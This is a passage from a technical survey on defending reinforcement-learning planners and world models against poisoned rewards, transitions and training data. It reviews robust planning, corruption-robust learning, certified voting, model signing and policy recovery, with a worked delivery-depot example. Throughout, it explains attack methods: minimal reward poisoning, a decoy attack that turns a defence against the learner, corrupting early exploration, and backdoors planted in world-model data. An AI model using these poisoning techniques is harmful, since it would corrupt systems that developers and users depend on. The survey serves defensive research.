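The mixture of plans that minimises regret recovers 0.083 of the 0.2 deliveries a round lost to the attack, but it loses 0.042 a round when the model is clean. It therefore increases average deliveries only if the probability of this particular poisoning is above one in three. With 1,000 rounds left, the 35-run test was worth running once that probability exceeded about 2.2%. The threshold for the test is much lower because testing stops once the learner has an answer, whereas the mixture keeps losing deliveries on a clean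 model for as long as it is used.

The learner doesn't have to keep mixing routes for ever, though. A mixture that sends 42% of rounds down route B produces 35 runs there in about 84 rounds, and if the learner records the results, it has carried out the test. Minimising regret is therefore reasonable at first, when the learner has no idea how likely poisoning is, but it becomes a poor choice once the learner has those results.

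Regret is also harder to compute in larger environments. The best policy, which the learner is compared with, changes with the model, so the choice of model in one state affects the comparison in all the others. The robust Bellman equation therefore doesn't apply directly, even when the set of models is rectangular.

### Working backwards from a cheap attack

These sets include every possible error within the radius. An attacker with a purpose and a budget would make only some of those errors, and a learner that knows how the attacker chooses can work out which true models are consistent with the poisoned one. Banihashem and colleagues use this idea to build a full defence against poisoned rewards in the 2023 journal version of their paper.

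The attacker knows the true rewards and makes the smallest change to them that leaves the target policy better than every other policy by a set margin. The size of the change is the square root of the summed squares of the changes to individual rewards. The learner sees the poisoned rewards and the true transition probabilities, and it knows how the attacker measures the size of a change. It doesn't know the true rewards, but it can find the target policy by planning with the poisoned ones, since the attack makes that policy the unique optimum.

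We can treat each possible table of rewards as a point in space. The tables in which the target policy wins by the required margin form a region with flat walls, one for each neighbour of the target policy. The attack that changes the rewards least goes from the true table to the nearest point of this region, so it meets the walls it reaches at right angles. The learner sees the poisoned table and can work out the direction back to the true table, but not the distance.

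The attacker lands on a wall only where the neighbour trails by exactly the margin. If a neighbour trails by more, that wall played no part in the attack. The pairs of state and action whose gap equals the margin therefore identify every direction in which the attacker could have moved. Banihashem and colleagues prove that a table R could be the true one if and only if

R = R̂ + Σ α(s, a) · (ψ(s, a) − ψ†), with every α(s, a) ≥ 0.

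R̂ is the poisoned table, and the sum runs over the pairs whose gap equals the margin. ψ† lists the discounted share of time that the target policy spends on each state and action, and ψ(s, a) is the same list for the neighbour that takes action a in state s. The numbers α are unknown and have no upper limit.

A policy's score is the sum of the rewards, each weighted by the time the policy spends on it, so the formula for rewards also applies to scores. The true score of any policy π is its poisoned score plus, for each of these pairs, α(s, a) times the overlap of π's own list with ψ(s, a) − ψ†. If any of these overlaps is negative, a large α can make the true score arbitrarily low. Otherwise, the true score is at least the poisoned one. So the learner chooses the policy with the highest poisoned score among those with no negative overlaps. This is a linear program, which standard software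 solves efficiently. The resulting policy has the best possible worst case, and its true score is at least its poisoned score.

At the depot, the smallest attack by this measure changes both routes, so the learner sees 0.85 for A and 0.75 for B. Working backwards, the learner infers true rates of 0.85 − α for A and 0.75 + α for B. These add up to 1.6, so a learner that takes each route half the time earns 0.8 whatever α is. A learner that always takes A might earn 0.85 or far less, and here it earns 0.7.

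Banihashem and colleagues illustrate the same effect with seven actions and a margin of 1. The action the attacker wants the learner to choose is truly worth 3, and the best action is worth 10. The attack raises the apparent value of the attacker's action to 8 and lowers that of its two strongest rivals to 7. The defence picks at random among these three actions and earns 22/3 on average, or about 7.3.

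### What the learner has to know about the attacker

If the learner does not know the attacker's margin, Banihashem and colleagues have it choose an upper limit and find the smallest gap between the target policy and any neighbour. If that gap is within the limit, the learner assumes it is the attacker's margin and plans as before. If the gap is larger, the learner treats the rewards as clean and follows the plan.

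When an attack of the assumed kind has taken place, this works as well as knowing the margin, provided the limit isn't too low. Such an attack leaves at least one gap exactly equal to the margin, and none smaller, so the smallest gap is the margin. If the limit is too low, the learner adopts the target policy and has no protection. Setting it too high does harm only when the rewards are clean. Every clean table has a smallest gap, and if that gap is below the limit, the learner gives up reward to guard against an attack that never happened. In the seven-action example, with the best action worth 10 and the runner-up 9, it would lose 0.5.

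A strategic attacker can exploit the limit by choosing a margin above it, though a larger margin takes more effort to achieve. Banihashem and colleagues leave open how the attacker would then settle on a margin and the learner on a limit.

They also examine what happens when the learner doesn't know how the attacker measures cost. If the attacker might not care about cost at all, no defence has any guarantee, since the true rewards could be anything. If the attacker instead minimises a p-norm for some unknown finite p, the learner has the crude but safe option of never taking the action its model recommends. Such an attacker only ever lowers the rewards of the other actions, so a policy that uses only those actions earns at least what the model predicts. Finding the best defence in this case is NP-hard.

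When the attacker minimises the largest single change, some poisoned tables allow no guarantee, because the attacker can make smaller changes without increasing that maximum, and these needn't follow a pattern. This is a problem because researchers usually measure attacks on planners by their largest change.

### The chain experiment and its limits

Banihashem and colleagues tested the defence on Rakhsha and colleagues' chain of four states, with the reward in the first state set to −2.5. The best policy moves back and forth between the two middle states, which each give a reward of 0.5. The attacker again wants the learner to always go right, this time with a margin of 0.1.

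The smallest successful attack changes four rewards. In the third state, it lowers the reward for going left from 0.5 to 0.07 and raises the reward for going right to 0.61. In the last state, it raises the reward for going right from −0.5 to 0.19. It also lowers the reward for going right in the second state, even though the target policy goes right there, because the best policy makes this move more often.

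| Policy | Score with true rewards | Score with poisoned rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Best policy | 0.34 | −0.03 |
| Target policy | −0.42 | 0.11 |
| Defence, with the limit on the margin set at 0.2 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The defended learner goes left in the third state 94% of the time and otherwise does what the attacker wanted. It recovers about 60% of the loss, and its true score matches its forecast, as the theorem guarantees.

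On two further tasks, with nine and 18 states, the defence clearly beat the target policy whenever the limit was at least the attacker's margin. The researchers then added random noise to the rewards. Noise added after the attack did more damage than noise added before it, because it disturbs the exact ties that the learner looks for. With a looser tolerance, the learner found more of the ties but also picked up false ones when there was no noise. Even so, the defence did better on average than having none. It ran in under two seconds on a chain of 100 states.

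The defence policy has a guaranteed floor, but it can still do worse than the target policy. Banihashem and colleagues compare the two in their 2021 preprint. When actions don't affect which states follow, the defence roughly halves the loss. At the depot, the loss falls by exactly half, from 0.2 to 0.1. When actions do affect the next state, a similar bound holds as long as each of the overlaps is at least as large for the defence policy as for the target policy. If this fails for even one of the tied pairs, there are true rewards under which the defence does worse than the target policy by an arbitrarily large amount.

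The defence can also backfire if the attacker doesn't keep its changes as small as possible. Suppose there is a third route to the depot, C, with a true success rate of 0.2. The attacker leaves A at 0.7, lowers B from 0.9 to 0.5 and raises C to 0.6. C now has the smallest gap, so the defence splits its rounds between A and C. It forecasts a success rate of 0.65 but achieves 0.45, when the undefended plan would have achieved 0.7. By the measure the attacker is assumed to use, this decoy takes changes more than two and a half times as large as the smallest attack needs, but an attacker who can overwrite a file may not care about their size.

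### Choosing the parameter against an attacker who adapts

Nika, Singla and Radanovic (2023), in *Online Defense Strategies for Reinforcement Learning Against Adaptive Reward Poisoning*, treat the choice of parameter as a repeated game. Each round has a new table of true rewards. The attacker picks a margin and poisons the table, while the defender picks a margin to assume and plans against an attack with that margin. Afterwards the attacker sees the defender's choice, its policy and its method of choosing, while the defender sees only the true reward it earned.

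The defender uses Exp3, a standard algorithm for repeated choices against an opponent. Exp3 assigns each option a probability and raises it for options that have given high rewards, with extra weight on results from options it seldom tries. With D options and T rounds, the defender's total shortfall against the best single option in hindsight grows no faster than √(T · D · ln D). For 20 options and 10,000 rounds, that is about 770, or less than 0.08 a round, ignoring a constant factor. Nika and colleagues prove that no method can improve on the √T growth when the true rewards can change arbitrarily between rounds.

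If the true rewards come from the same distribution every round, a second algorithm reduces the growth to log T against a fixed margin and to about T^(1/3) or T^(1/4) against attackers who learn in certain standard ways. But the defender must observe the true rewards and the attacker's strategy after every round, which few victims could do.

Nika and colleagues also show that defenders who know less can keep falling behind by a constant amount every round. This can happen to a defender who ignores the poisoned table and learns only from past results. It can also happen to one who uses the table but doesn't know the attack method, if the attacker switches between methods. Both are compared with a defender who knows the method and has picked the best parameter, which is a demanding standard. But a small shortfall against that standard can make a defence look better than it is, because even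 the best parameter may leave the learner far from what it could earn with clean rewards.

In their experiment on the nine-state task, the Exp3 defender chose among 20 margins. A rival that ignored the attack and used Exp3 to choose directly among all 512 policies had barely begun to catch up by round 10,000, and a defender that always assumed a margin of 0.5 never caught up. The defender in this experiment plans as if its assumed margin were exact, so overestimating it lowers the reward, whereas Banihashem and colleagues' rule takes the smallest gap and tolerates overestimates. With that rule, the defender could usually have read the margin from the poisoned table without trial and error. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the learning method works than that it is needed. Showing a need would require attacks whose margin can't be read from the table.

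The game also assumes that the defender learns its true reward after each round and then plays again. A planner that receives one model and uses it once has no results to learn from.

### Poisoned transitions

Banihashem and colleagues' defence relies on knowing the true transition probabilities. With these, the learner can calculate exactly how much time each policy spends on each action. Each policy's score is then a weighted sum of the unknown rewards, so the set of possible true reward tables has a simple shape. If the attacker alters the transitions, the calculated time shares are wrong. The constraints in the attacker's problem are also no longer linear, so the learner would have to work backwards from an attack that even the attacker can compute only approximately.

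Off-path poisoning is easier to invert because the attacker solves a separate small problem for each rival action. Suppose the learner at the depot knows that any attack left route A unchanged and lowered B only as far as necessary. B trails A by exactly 0.1, so B's true rate may be anything from 0.6 to 1.

But a learner that maximises its worst case will still take route A. The same is true of any off-path poisoning, whether it alters transitions or rewards. The target policy earns its forecast under every candidate model. The supplied model is also a candidate, since it may not have been altered, and every other policy earns less under it. So no other policy can have a better worst case. The defence against reward poisoning avoids this problem only because its attacker also inflates the target policy's rewards, which makes the forecast for that policy unsafe.

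Minimising the maximum regret gives a different answer. With A's rate at 0.7 and B's between 0.6 and 1, the learner can lose up to 0.1 by wrongly taking B and up to 0.3 by wrongly taking A, so it should take B three times out of four. This earns 0.85 a round if B's true rate is 0.9 and 0.625 if the model is clean. Knowing which way the attacker must have pushed recovers 0.15 of the 0.2 deliveries lost, compared with 0.083 for the symmetrical radius, but it also raises the loss on a clean model from 0.042 to 0.075. Evidence from route A doesn't show the learner whether its model is clean or poisoned.

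## Learning a sound policy from partly corrupted experience

At the depot, worst-case planning fails because the learner has no reliable data about route B. A learner that builds its own model from experience may have plenty of genuine data with some false records mixed in. If it can assume that an attacker falsified only a limited amount of the data, it may find a good policy without working out which records are false.

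### Corruption budgets

The assumed limit is the corruption budget, and its definition depends on how the learner gets its data.

An online learner acts in the real environment for T episodes of H steps each, and the environment resets after each episode. The attacker changes the rewards or transitions in some of these episodes. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) defines C as the number of episodes that the attacker changes. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) instead defines C as the total size of the changes, so a slight change adds less to C than a drastic one. In both papers, the learner doesn't know C and tries to keep its total regret over the T episodes low, as measured in the unchanged environment.

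An offline learner receives a fixed data set and can't collect more. In *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) let the attacker inspect all N records and replace a fraction ε of them with any records it likes.

Wei and colleagues explain that if an attacker can change the transitions in every episode, no learner can guarantee that its average regret will shrink to zero, so some limit on the corruption is necessary. Changes to rewards alone are much easier to handle. As long as the transitions stay fixed, existing algorithms perform almost as well when the rewards differ in every episode as when they stay the same.

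### Exploring under attack

Most online learners explore optimistically. They choose the action with the highest sum of average reward and a bonus that shrinks as they try the action more often. An attacker can exploit this by corrupting the early trials.

Suppose a learner at the depot has T = 10,000 rounds and uses the common bonus √(2 ln T/n), where n is the number of runs on a route so far. The attacker makes every run on route B count as a failure. After 34 runs, B's total has dropped to 0.74. A's total can't fall below that within 10,000 rounds, so the learner never takes B again. The attacker has falsified at most 34 rounds, and the learner loses about 2,000 deliveries.

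Lykouris and colleagues protect against this by running several learners side by side, each with a different tolerance for corruption. Learner number l receives each episode with probability of about 1/2^l. With 34 corrupted episodes out of 10,000, the sixth learner receives about 156 episodes, of which about 0.5 are corrupted on average. It learns slowly, but a small extra bonus is enough to protect its estimates. The less tolerant learners use more data and learn faster, but they may choose only from actions that the more tolerant learners haven't ruled out. If corrupted episodes make B look bad to a fast learner, a slower one can prevent it from wrongly choosing A once the slower one has enough evidence to rule A out.

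This supervision is harder when actions affect which states follow. A fast learner's policy may lead to states the tolerant learner has never visited and so can't evaluate. The algorithm therefore sometimes switches to a more tolerant learner partway through an episode. Lykouris and colleagues show that a simpler method, choosing at random among all actions not yet ruled out, can have regret that grows exponentially with episode length.

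Their guarantee weakens quickly as C grows, because C multiplies the ordinary regret of about √T. *Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) replaced this product with a sum that still included C². Wei and colleagues reduced the extra regret to a term proportional to C, which matches a known lower bound. The table compares the three forms for a million episodes, leaving out constants and factors such as the number of states. The total reward in each episode is at most 1, so a regret bound above a million guarantees nothing.

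| Form of the regret limit | C = 100 | C = 1,000 | C = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1 + C)√T + C² | 111,000 | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| √T + C² | 11,000 | no guarantee | no guarantee |
| √T + C | 1,100 | 2,000 | 11,000 |

Wei and colleagues achieve the last form without knowing C by running several copies of an algorithm, each set for a different amount of corruption. A copy set for more corruption is safer but explores more, so it should collect less reward when there is little corruption. If a copy set for little corruption nevertheless collects much less reward than a more cautious one, its setting is probably wrong. The learner can therefore adjust to the amount of corruption without identifying any corrupted episodes.

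### Giving less weight to influential records

These algorithms work best when the learner can keep separate counts for each state and action. *Towards Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Against Adversarial Corruption* (Ye, He and colleagues, 2024) studies a learner that chooses from a list of candidate models. These models may generalise from one action to another. The learner knows the rewards, and the true model is on the list.

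Without an attacker, such a learner would normally favour the model with the highest likelihood, meaning the one that gives the recorded transitions the highest probability. Ye and colleagues divide each record's contribution to the log-likelihood by

σ = max{1, U/α}.

U measures how much the candidate models' predictions differ for this state and action, relative to how much they differ on earlier records. It is large when models that fit the earlier records about equally well make very different predictions here. α is a constant that the learner sets lower when it expects more corruption.

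The method therefore gives less weight to the records that could most change the learner's estimates, whether or not they are false. A learner would seek out these records to test its model, but they also do the most damage if false. The harm from a false record is roughly the size of the corruption multiplied by U. Dividing by σ limits this harm to α per unit of corruption, so the total is at most about α · C.

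In the tabular case, U is roughly one over the square root of the weight the learner has already given to records of the same action. If α = 0.2 and that weight is 4, then U = 0.5 and σ = 2.5, so the next record counts as 0.4 of a record. Once the weight reaches 25, every further record counts in full. The first few runs on route B can therefore no longer determine what the learner concludes about it.

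After each episode, the learner keeps every model whose weighted log-likelihood is close to the best. It then picks the most optimistic of these models, follows that model's best policy for an episode and adds the results to its data. Apart from logarithmic factors, Ye and colleagues prove that its regret is at most about

H · log B · √(T · log|M| · E) + C · H · E.

|M| is the number of candidate models, and B limits how far any candidate's transition probabilities can differ from the true ones, as a ratio. E is the eluder dimension, roughly the number of different state-action pairs the learner has to see before it can predict the rest. If d features describe each state and action and the transition probabilities are linear in them, E is about d. In that case, Ye and colleagues also construct an environment in which every algorithm has an expected regret of at least (H − 2)(d − 1)C/64, so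 the corruption term can't be much smaller.

C is a stricter measure than it may appear, because Ye and colleagues count the largest relative change in the probability of any next state at each observed step. If an attacker lowers route B's success rate from 0.9 to 0.6, the chance of failure rises from 0.1 to 0.4, a relative increase of 3. Each such run therefore uses 3 units of the budget, although the total variation distance is only 0.3.

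If the learner doesn't know C, it has to choose a tolerance. The regret then grows with the tolerance rather than the actual corruption, and the guarantee no longer holds if the corruption exceeds the tolerance. A tolerance of around √T adds little to the regret the learner would have anyway. For 10,000 rounds at the depot, this tolerance is about 100 units, or 33 altered runs on B.

Ye and colleagues present no experiments. Their algorithm searches the whole list of models in every episode, which is impractical for a neural network. They suggest training several networks from different random starts and using the networks' disagreement to estimate U, but leave this to future work.

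### Unavoidable loss with a fixed data set

An offline learner can't overcome an attack by collecting more data. Zhang and colleagues show that some loss is unavoidable, even if the attacker changes only rewards and the learner decides in advance how often the data should include each action.

Suppose a table has 100 states and two actions per state, or 200 state-action pairs. At least one pair has no more than 0.5% of the records. An attacker who can change 0.1% of all records can falsify a fifth of that pair's records and raise its average reward by 0.2. If the pair now looks better than an alternative by 0.1, it may really be better or worse by 0.1. The records are the same in both cases, so whichever action the learner picks, it will lose 0.1 a step in one of them. A larger data set doesn't help if the attacker can still change the same fraction.

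In general, the unavoidable loss is proportional to d · H · ε, where d is the number of features. A table has one feature for each state-action pair. This is worse than in ordinary robust statistics, where the error in estimating a single average can often be kept independent of the dimension. Here, the learner must estimate many averages, and the attacker can concentrate all its corruption on one of them. *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness* (2025) theoretically analyses sparse problems, in which only a few of many features matter, so the total number of features may overstate the difficulty.

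The overall share of false records can also be misleading. If the depot's log contains 10,000 runs but only 100 on route B, the 30 relabelled runs that lower B's figure from 0.9 to 0.6 make up 0.3% of the log.

Zhang and colleagues' algorithm works backwards from the last step, as value iteration does. At each step, it predicts the reward plus the value of the next state from the features, using robust regression, a way of fitting a line that limits the influence of a small share of bad data. If the data covers every action, the algorithm doesn't need to know ε, and the loss has two parts. One shrinks as the data set grows, and the other is proportional to ε divided by the coverage, which in a table is the share of records on the rarest pair. In the depot log, that ratio is 0.3%/1% = 0.3, the same as the error in B's success rate.

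If the data may not cover every action, the algorithm subtracts a penalty from each estimate. In the tabular case, the penalty is roughly H · √(ε/share), where the share is the fraction of records on that state and action. With ε = 0.3% and a single step, the penalty is 0.55 for route B and 0.055 for route A. The learner takes A, and would even if the log were clean and showed B succeeding 90% of the time. The learner is guaranteed to do nearly as well as any policy that the data covers well, which here is the policy of staying on A.

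The learner needs ε, or an upper limit on it, to calculate the penalty. Zhang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid this requirement. Suppose 99% of the logged runs are on route A, half of them successful, and the other 1% are on route B, all successful. The log may be genuine, or B may always fail and the attacker may have relabelled those runs as successes. A learner guaranteed to find the best policy from clean data has to choose B, which loses 0.5 a round if the log is false. Choosing A to guard against corruption loses the same amount if the log is genuine. An upper limit of 1% on the corruption doesn't help, because it leaves both cases possible. An online learner could find out which is true by trying B a few times.

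Later methods extend these results to other kinds of model. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye and Yang, 2023) uses similar weights for value estimates that needn't be linear. The data needs to cover only a single good policy, but the learner must be given the total corruption. Ye and colleagues also adapt their model-based method to fixed data by keeping the weights but replacing optimism with worst-case planning over the models that fit the data. If the data covers all actions well, the extra loss is proportional to the total corruption divided by the number of recorded episodes.

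None of this guarantees that a large neural network will cope with false data, so researchers have tested such networks by experiment. *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2025) examines implicit Q-learning, a common offline method that estimates values without building a model. Both the standard version and a robust variant performed much worse when the recorded observations or several parts of the records were corrupted. Performance on standard benchmarks improved, under both random and adversarial corruption, when the researchers trained the networks to find weights whose error stays low after small changes to those weights. But an average improvement doesn't limit the damage from an attack designed to defeat this kind of training.

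### Certification by vote

Certification gives a guarantee for a particular trained system. Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *COPA*, certify how many false trajectories a system can tolerate. A trajectory is the full record of one episode. Their method has four steps:

1. Split the trajectories into separate parts, using a fixed rule that depends only on the content of each trajectory.
2. Train one policy on each part.
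3. In each state, take the action with the most votes.
4. Use the margin of the vote to work out how many trajectories an attacker would have to add or remove to change the result.

Adding or removing one trajectory affects only one part, so it changes at most one vote. If 35 of 50 policies vote to brake and 15 vote to continue, the attacker has to change at least ten votes to produce a tie. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, because the new one may fall into a different part. The guarantee holds for any training method, so it would also cover policies each produced by planning with a separate transition table.

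Margins are narrow in some states, such as when a ball approaches the paddle in a video game. Wu and colleagues therefore also try adding up the votes over several recent states, which helps when the right action seldom changes. For deterministic environments, they also calculate a lower limit on total reward by following every sequence of actions that the attacker could cause and finding the one with the lowest reward.

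The tests used two Atari games and a simulated motorway. In the Atari game Freeway, where the player crosses a busy road, the data set had 121,892 trajectories, and the highest tolerance at any step was about 0.02% of these, or roughly 24. In Breakout, the highest tolerance was about 0.01% of 209,049 trajectories.

The number of policies limits how much false data the method can tolerate. Even if all 50 policies agree, an attacker who changes 25 votes can produce a tie, however large the data set is. To tolerate false data in 1% of the Freeway trajectories, the method would need more than 2,400 policies, each trained on about 50 trajectories.

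Voting also lowers rewards when nobody has poisoned the data. The table shows average rewards over 20 runs with clean data, all using the same basic training algorithm.

| Task | One policy | 50 policies, votes on the current state | 50 policies, votes over up to five states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 12.00 | 10.95 | 11.90 |
| Breakout | 97.60 | 60.25 | 45.00 |
| Highway | 28.90 | 29.05 | 22.51 |

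The single policy's scores in Breakout varied so much between runs that the size of the loss there is uncertain. The defence also takes much more computation. Wu and colleagues trained each Atari policy for as long as the single policy, so 50 policies took 50 times as much training. Running one episode of Freeway with votes over several states took 79 seconds instead of 2.5.

Splitting the data can also weaken the evidence about rare actions. Suppose the depot log is split into 50 parts, each containing two of the 100 runs on route B. If B's true success rate is 0.9, both runs succeed in about 40 of the parts, and the policies trained on those parts vote for B. An attacker can switch one of these votes by adding one failed run, because two successes in three is below A's rate of 0.7. Sixteen added runs are enough to make A win, compared with 29 if the learner had kept the log together. Voting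 is therefore most useful when the training method gives no other way to limit the effect of a false record.

*COPA* was the first method of this kind, and *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) continues the work on certified defences.

### When there is no clean majority

All these methods need genuine data to outweigh false data for each action that matters. This may be realistic for a world model that a developer fine-tunes on local recordings, since Hu and colleagues' attacker changes only a limited share of the recordings. The developer could also try to remove suspect recordings before training, but would have to tell them apart from genuine ones.

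The assumption fails when the learner trains in a poisoned simulator, because every simulated run on route B comes from the false model. A higher tolerance doesn't help, because the corruption will exceed any tolerance before the learner gives up on B. Suppose the learner tolerates a total change of K in B's success rate, summed over all runs. It sees B succeed 60% of the time and adds a bonus of K/n after n runs, so it keeps trying B until 0.6 + K/n falls below 0.7, which happens after n = 10K runs. By then the simulator has lowered B's success rate by 0.3 in each run, a total change of 3K.

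Adding real experience doesn't restore the guarantee if the learner treats all its data alike. With a million simulated runs on B and 1,000 real ones, 99.9% of the records are false. But the learner can distinguish real runs from simulated ones, and a few dozen real runs are enough to test the simulator.

Voting fails in the same way. If a learner splits a million runs from the poisoned simulator into 50 parts and trains a policy on each, all 50 policies will choose route A. The unanimous vote gives the highest tolerance possible with 50 policies, but that tolerance only covers further changes to data that was already false.

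## The view that the source of the model must be secured and the policy repaired

On this view, the best time to stop poisoning is before the model reaches the learner, because a learner that trains only in a poisoned simulator has no genuine data to correct it. Statistical tests come later and need evidence that the learner may have no reason to collect. At the depot, a test needs about 35 runs on route B to expose the false success rate, whereas comparing the supplied table with the original file exposes it before the first round.

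The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper on securing the supply of AI models, notes that failures in AI systems are often subtle and may show up only over many interactions. Xu (2023), in *Environment Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, argues that a robust learner must withstand every kind of attack, but most weaknesses are unknown until someone exploits them. Xu concludes that learners also need a way to recover from successful attacks.

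### What a signature establishes

OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, notes that the team that trains a large model is usually not the team that deploys it. A digital signature protects the model in transit between them. The producer computes a hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the list of hashes with a private key. The user checks the signature with the matching public key, recomputes the hashes and rejects the model if any differ.

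Signed claims can cover more than a model's files. The Coalition for Secure AI also describes claims about how a producer built a model and from which inputs, and about the model's properties, such as a test score. In each case, the user first has to decide whether to trust the signer.

Suppose an engineer compiles an accurate table for the depot and signs it. An attacker who later changes 0.9 to 0.6 on the download server can't produce a valid signature, so the learner rejects the file. But if the attacker relabels 30 of the 100 logged runs before the engineer compiles the table, the engineer will sign the false figure in good faith. A dishonest engineer could also sign it knowingly. The signature doesn't prove that the table is true, but it does prove who released it, so users will know whom to stop trusting if someone later discovers the error.

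The timing of the signature also matters, because an insider could alter a model between the end of training and its publication. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends signing as early as possible and adding a second signature at publication. Users should check the signature after downloading the model and again just before loading it.

If the supplier also keeps earlier signed versions, users can compare each new table with the last. This is particularly useful against off-path poisoning, which the learner can't detect from its own experience. Comparing versions of a neural network is less informative, because ordinary retraining can change nearly every weight.

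Developers can already sign models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced software that signs models of any format or size, and NVIDIA describes signing each model version with the resulting standard. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains how the software can use certificates that last just long enough to sign one model. The software also records each signature in a log that the company can monitor, so an insider can't secretly release a model in the company's name.

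When Sigstore announced the software, signed data sets and trusted records of the training process were still planned. They would matter most against Hu and colleagues' attack, which alters a robot's recordings before fine-tuning. If the robot signed each recording, the developer could detect changes made by a compromised logging service, but a compromised robot could still sign false recordings.

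### Inspecting simulator code

A signed simulator can still contain harmful code, as in the attack by Rathbun and colleagues. A programmer who reads the code may find a rule that doesn't belong in a physical simulation, such as one that makes deliveries on route B fail more often after a particular sequence of actions. A false constant is harder to spot, because the programmer needs an outside measurement to know that a success rate of 0.6 for B, or a slightly low friction coefficient, is wrong.

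The programmer also has to know that the program in use matches the code. With a reproducible build, anyone who compiles the same code with the same tools gets an identical file. If several people build the simulator separately and their files' hashes match the supplied file's hash, nobody has changed the program during compilation. But a matching hash doesn't show that the code is harmless, and a user can't hash a program that runs on a cloud provider's computers. The user could instead rerun some of the provider's episodes locally with the same random numbers and compare the results, provided the simulator gives identical results on both machines.

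Neither method works well for a world model. Its predictions depend on millions or billions of weights, and no line of code contains the success rate of route B. Retraining the network seldom reproduces the same weights, because parallel hardware can add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. Retraining also costs about as much as the original run. The user therefore depends heavily on the producer's account of the data and training process.

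### Comparing independently built models

Comparing the model with a second one can reveal false figures without a trial. Suppose the supplied table and another company's table are each based on 100 runs per route. Both give route A a success rate of 0.7, but the supplied table gives route B 0.6 and the other gives it 0.9. The difference on route B is about five standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

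The comparison doesn't show which table is wrong. If the learner has no reason to trust one more than the other, B's expected success rate is the average of the two tables' figures, 0.75. This is higher than A's 0.7, so the learner should start on B, where its deliveries will also test the tables. After ten deliveries, its chance of picking the wrong table is about 12%.

Comparing the tables works only if they come from separate sources. Suppose each company has a 1% chance of using falsified data about route B. If the risks are independent, the chance that both tables are false is one in 10,000. If both companies use the same log, the chance is still one in 100, and their agreement is no evidence that the figure is true. Even separate sources don't guarantee independence, because one attacker may target both.

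Developers often build world models from shared sources, such as a pretrained network, a set of web videos or a simulator. Liu and colleagues recommend that any monitor checking a world model's safety predictions be independent of that model, because otherwise both can contain the same error. They also recommend ensembles, groups of models whose disagreement indicates uncertainty, to reduce overconfident predictions. But models trained on the same poisoned recordings may agree on a false prediction.

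The predictions of independent world models also differ for harmless reasons, especially where the models have little data, so an attacker can hide small errors within whatever difference the user tolerates.

### Securing the whole life of a world model

A model that continues to learn needs to be checked after delivery as well as on delivery. Liu and colleagues divide a world model's life into seven stages, from collecting data to long-term use with memory and tools, and describe how a backdoor planted in the training data can pass through them. If its trigger causes a harmful action and the system stores the result as ordinary experience, later training can reinforce the backdoor.

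Their recommendations therefore cover deployment as well as the original supply. The table pairs the recommendations with the tests that Liu and colleagues found missing.

| Where poison can enter | Recommendation | Missing tests |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations, videos, maps and simulated data | Record the origin of every item, and check generated data for physical errors and signs of triggers | Standard amounts of poison, and tests of how synthetic data contaminates later models |
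| Pretrained networks and adapters | Treat them as supply-chain risks, even if they perform well on clean tasks | Shared collections of compromised networks, and standard audits for adapters |
| Feedback during use | Keep robot logs, human corrections and simulated runs separate from trusted validation data | Measurements of feedback poisoning and recovery time |
| Memory, tools and software updates | Restrict access, label sources, verify updates and allow a return to earlier versions | Long tests of whether poisoned memories and tools continue to affect behaviour |

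Most of this is advice rather than evidence of what works. Liu and colleagues found no benchmark that measures a world model's predictions under attack. They also list seven defences, apart from runtime safety checkers, that developers could adapt from related systems, including robot policies, autonomous vehicles and networks that process images and text. Success in those systems doesn't show that the defences would protect a world model.

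### Repairing the policy in the real environment

If a poisoned model gets past these checks, the learner may still be able to repair its policy. *Policy Resilience to Environment Poisoning Attacks on Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Qu and Rabinovich, 2023) describes a method for attacks that change physical settings during training, such as the height of terrain or the length of a pole. The laws that determine how these settings affect movement stay the same, so an agent that already knows the general form of those laws needs only a little real experience to estimate the correct settings.

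The method connects several separate learning systems to a central server and has three stages: preparation, diagnosis and recovery. Preparation takes place while the agents train, some or all of them in poisoned environments:

1. The server sends each system the parameters of a shared model that predicts the next state.
2. Each system trains its copy briefly on some of its own records, then measures the prediction error on other records.
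3. The systems send their errors back to the server, while their raw records stay private.
4. The server adjusts the shared model to reduce the average error after this brief training, and the process repeats.

Mathematically, the server looks for the parameters θ that minimise

(1/K) · Σ L_test(θ_i'), where θ_i' = θ − α · ∇L_train(θ).

The sum runs over all K systems. For each system, L_train and L_test are the prediction errors on the two sets of records. The gradient ∇L_train measures how the training error changes with the parameters, and α controls the size of the adjustment. The server therefore searches for a starting point from which a model can adapt quickly, which is a form of meta-learning.

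Diagnosis comes after training but before the policy officially enters service. The agent downloads the shared model, collects a few episodes in its real environment and adjusts the model to fit them. It doesn't need to find out whether anyone poisoned its training.

In the recovery stage, the agent uses the adjusted model to improve its policy. A model-based agent chooses each action with model predictive control. A model-free agent, which originally learned without planning through a model, uses short simulated sequences to correct its estimates of each action's value.

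Xu and colleagues first tested the method on a 5 × 5 grid with ten learning systems. With up to 80% of the systems poisoned, the agent's policy recovered to a good level within two real episodes, or at most 28 transitions according to Xu. With all ten poisoned, recovery was slightly slower and less complete. An agent that had to learn the real dynamics without the shared model failed to recover. When all ten systems were poisoned, an agent whose server just averaged their models also failed to recover.

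The results from tests that included clean systems probably overstate how well an agent can adapt to an unfamiliar environment. All ten systems started with the same terrain, so the clean ones gave the server information about the terrain that the poisoned agent would later face. The test with ten poisoned systems is more demanding because none of them did this.

The second task was CartPole, in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. All ten systems had poisoned training environments. The agent trained with a pole of length 0.5, then had to control poles of length 0.1 to 0.9.

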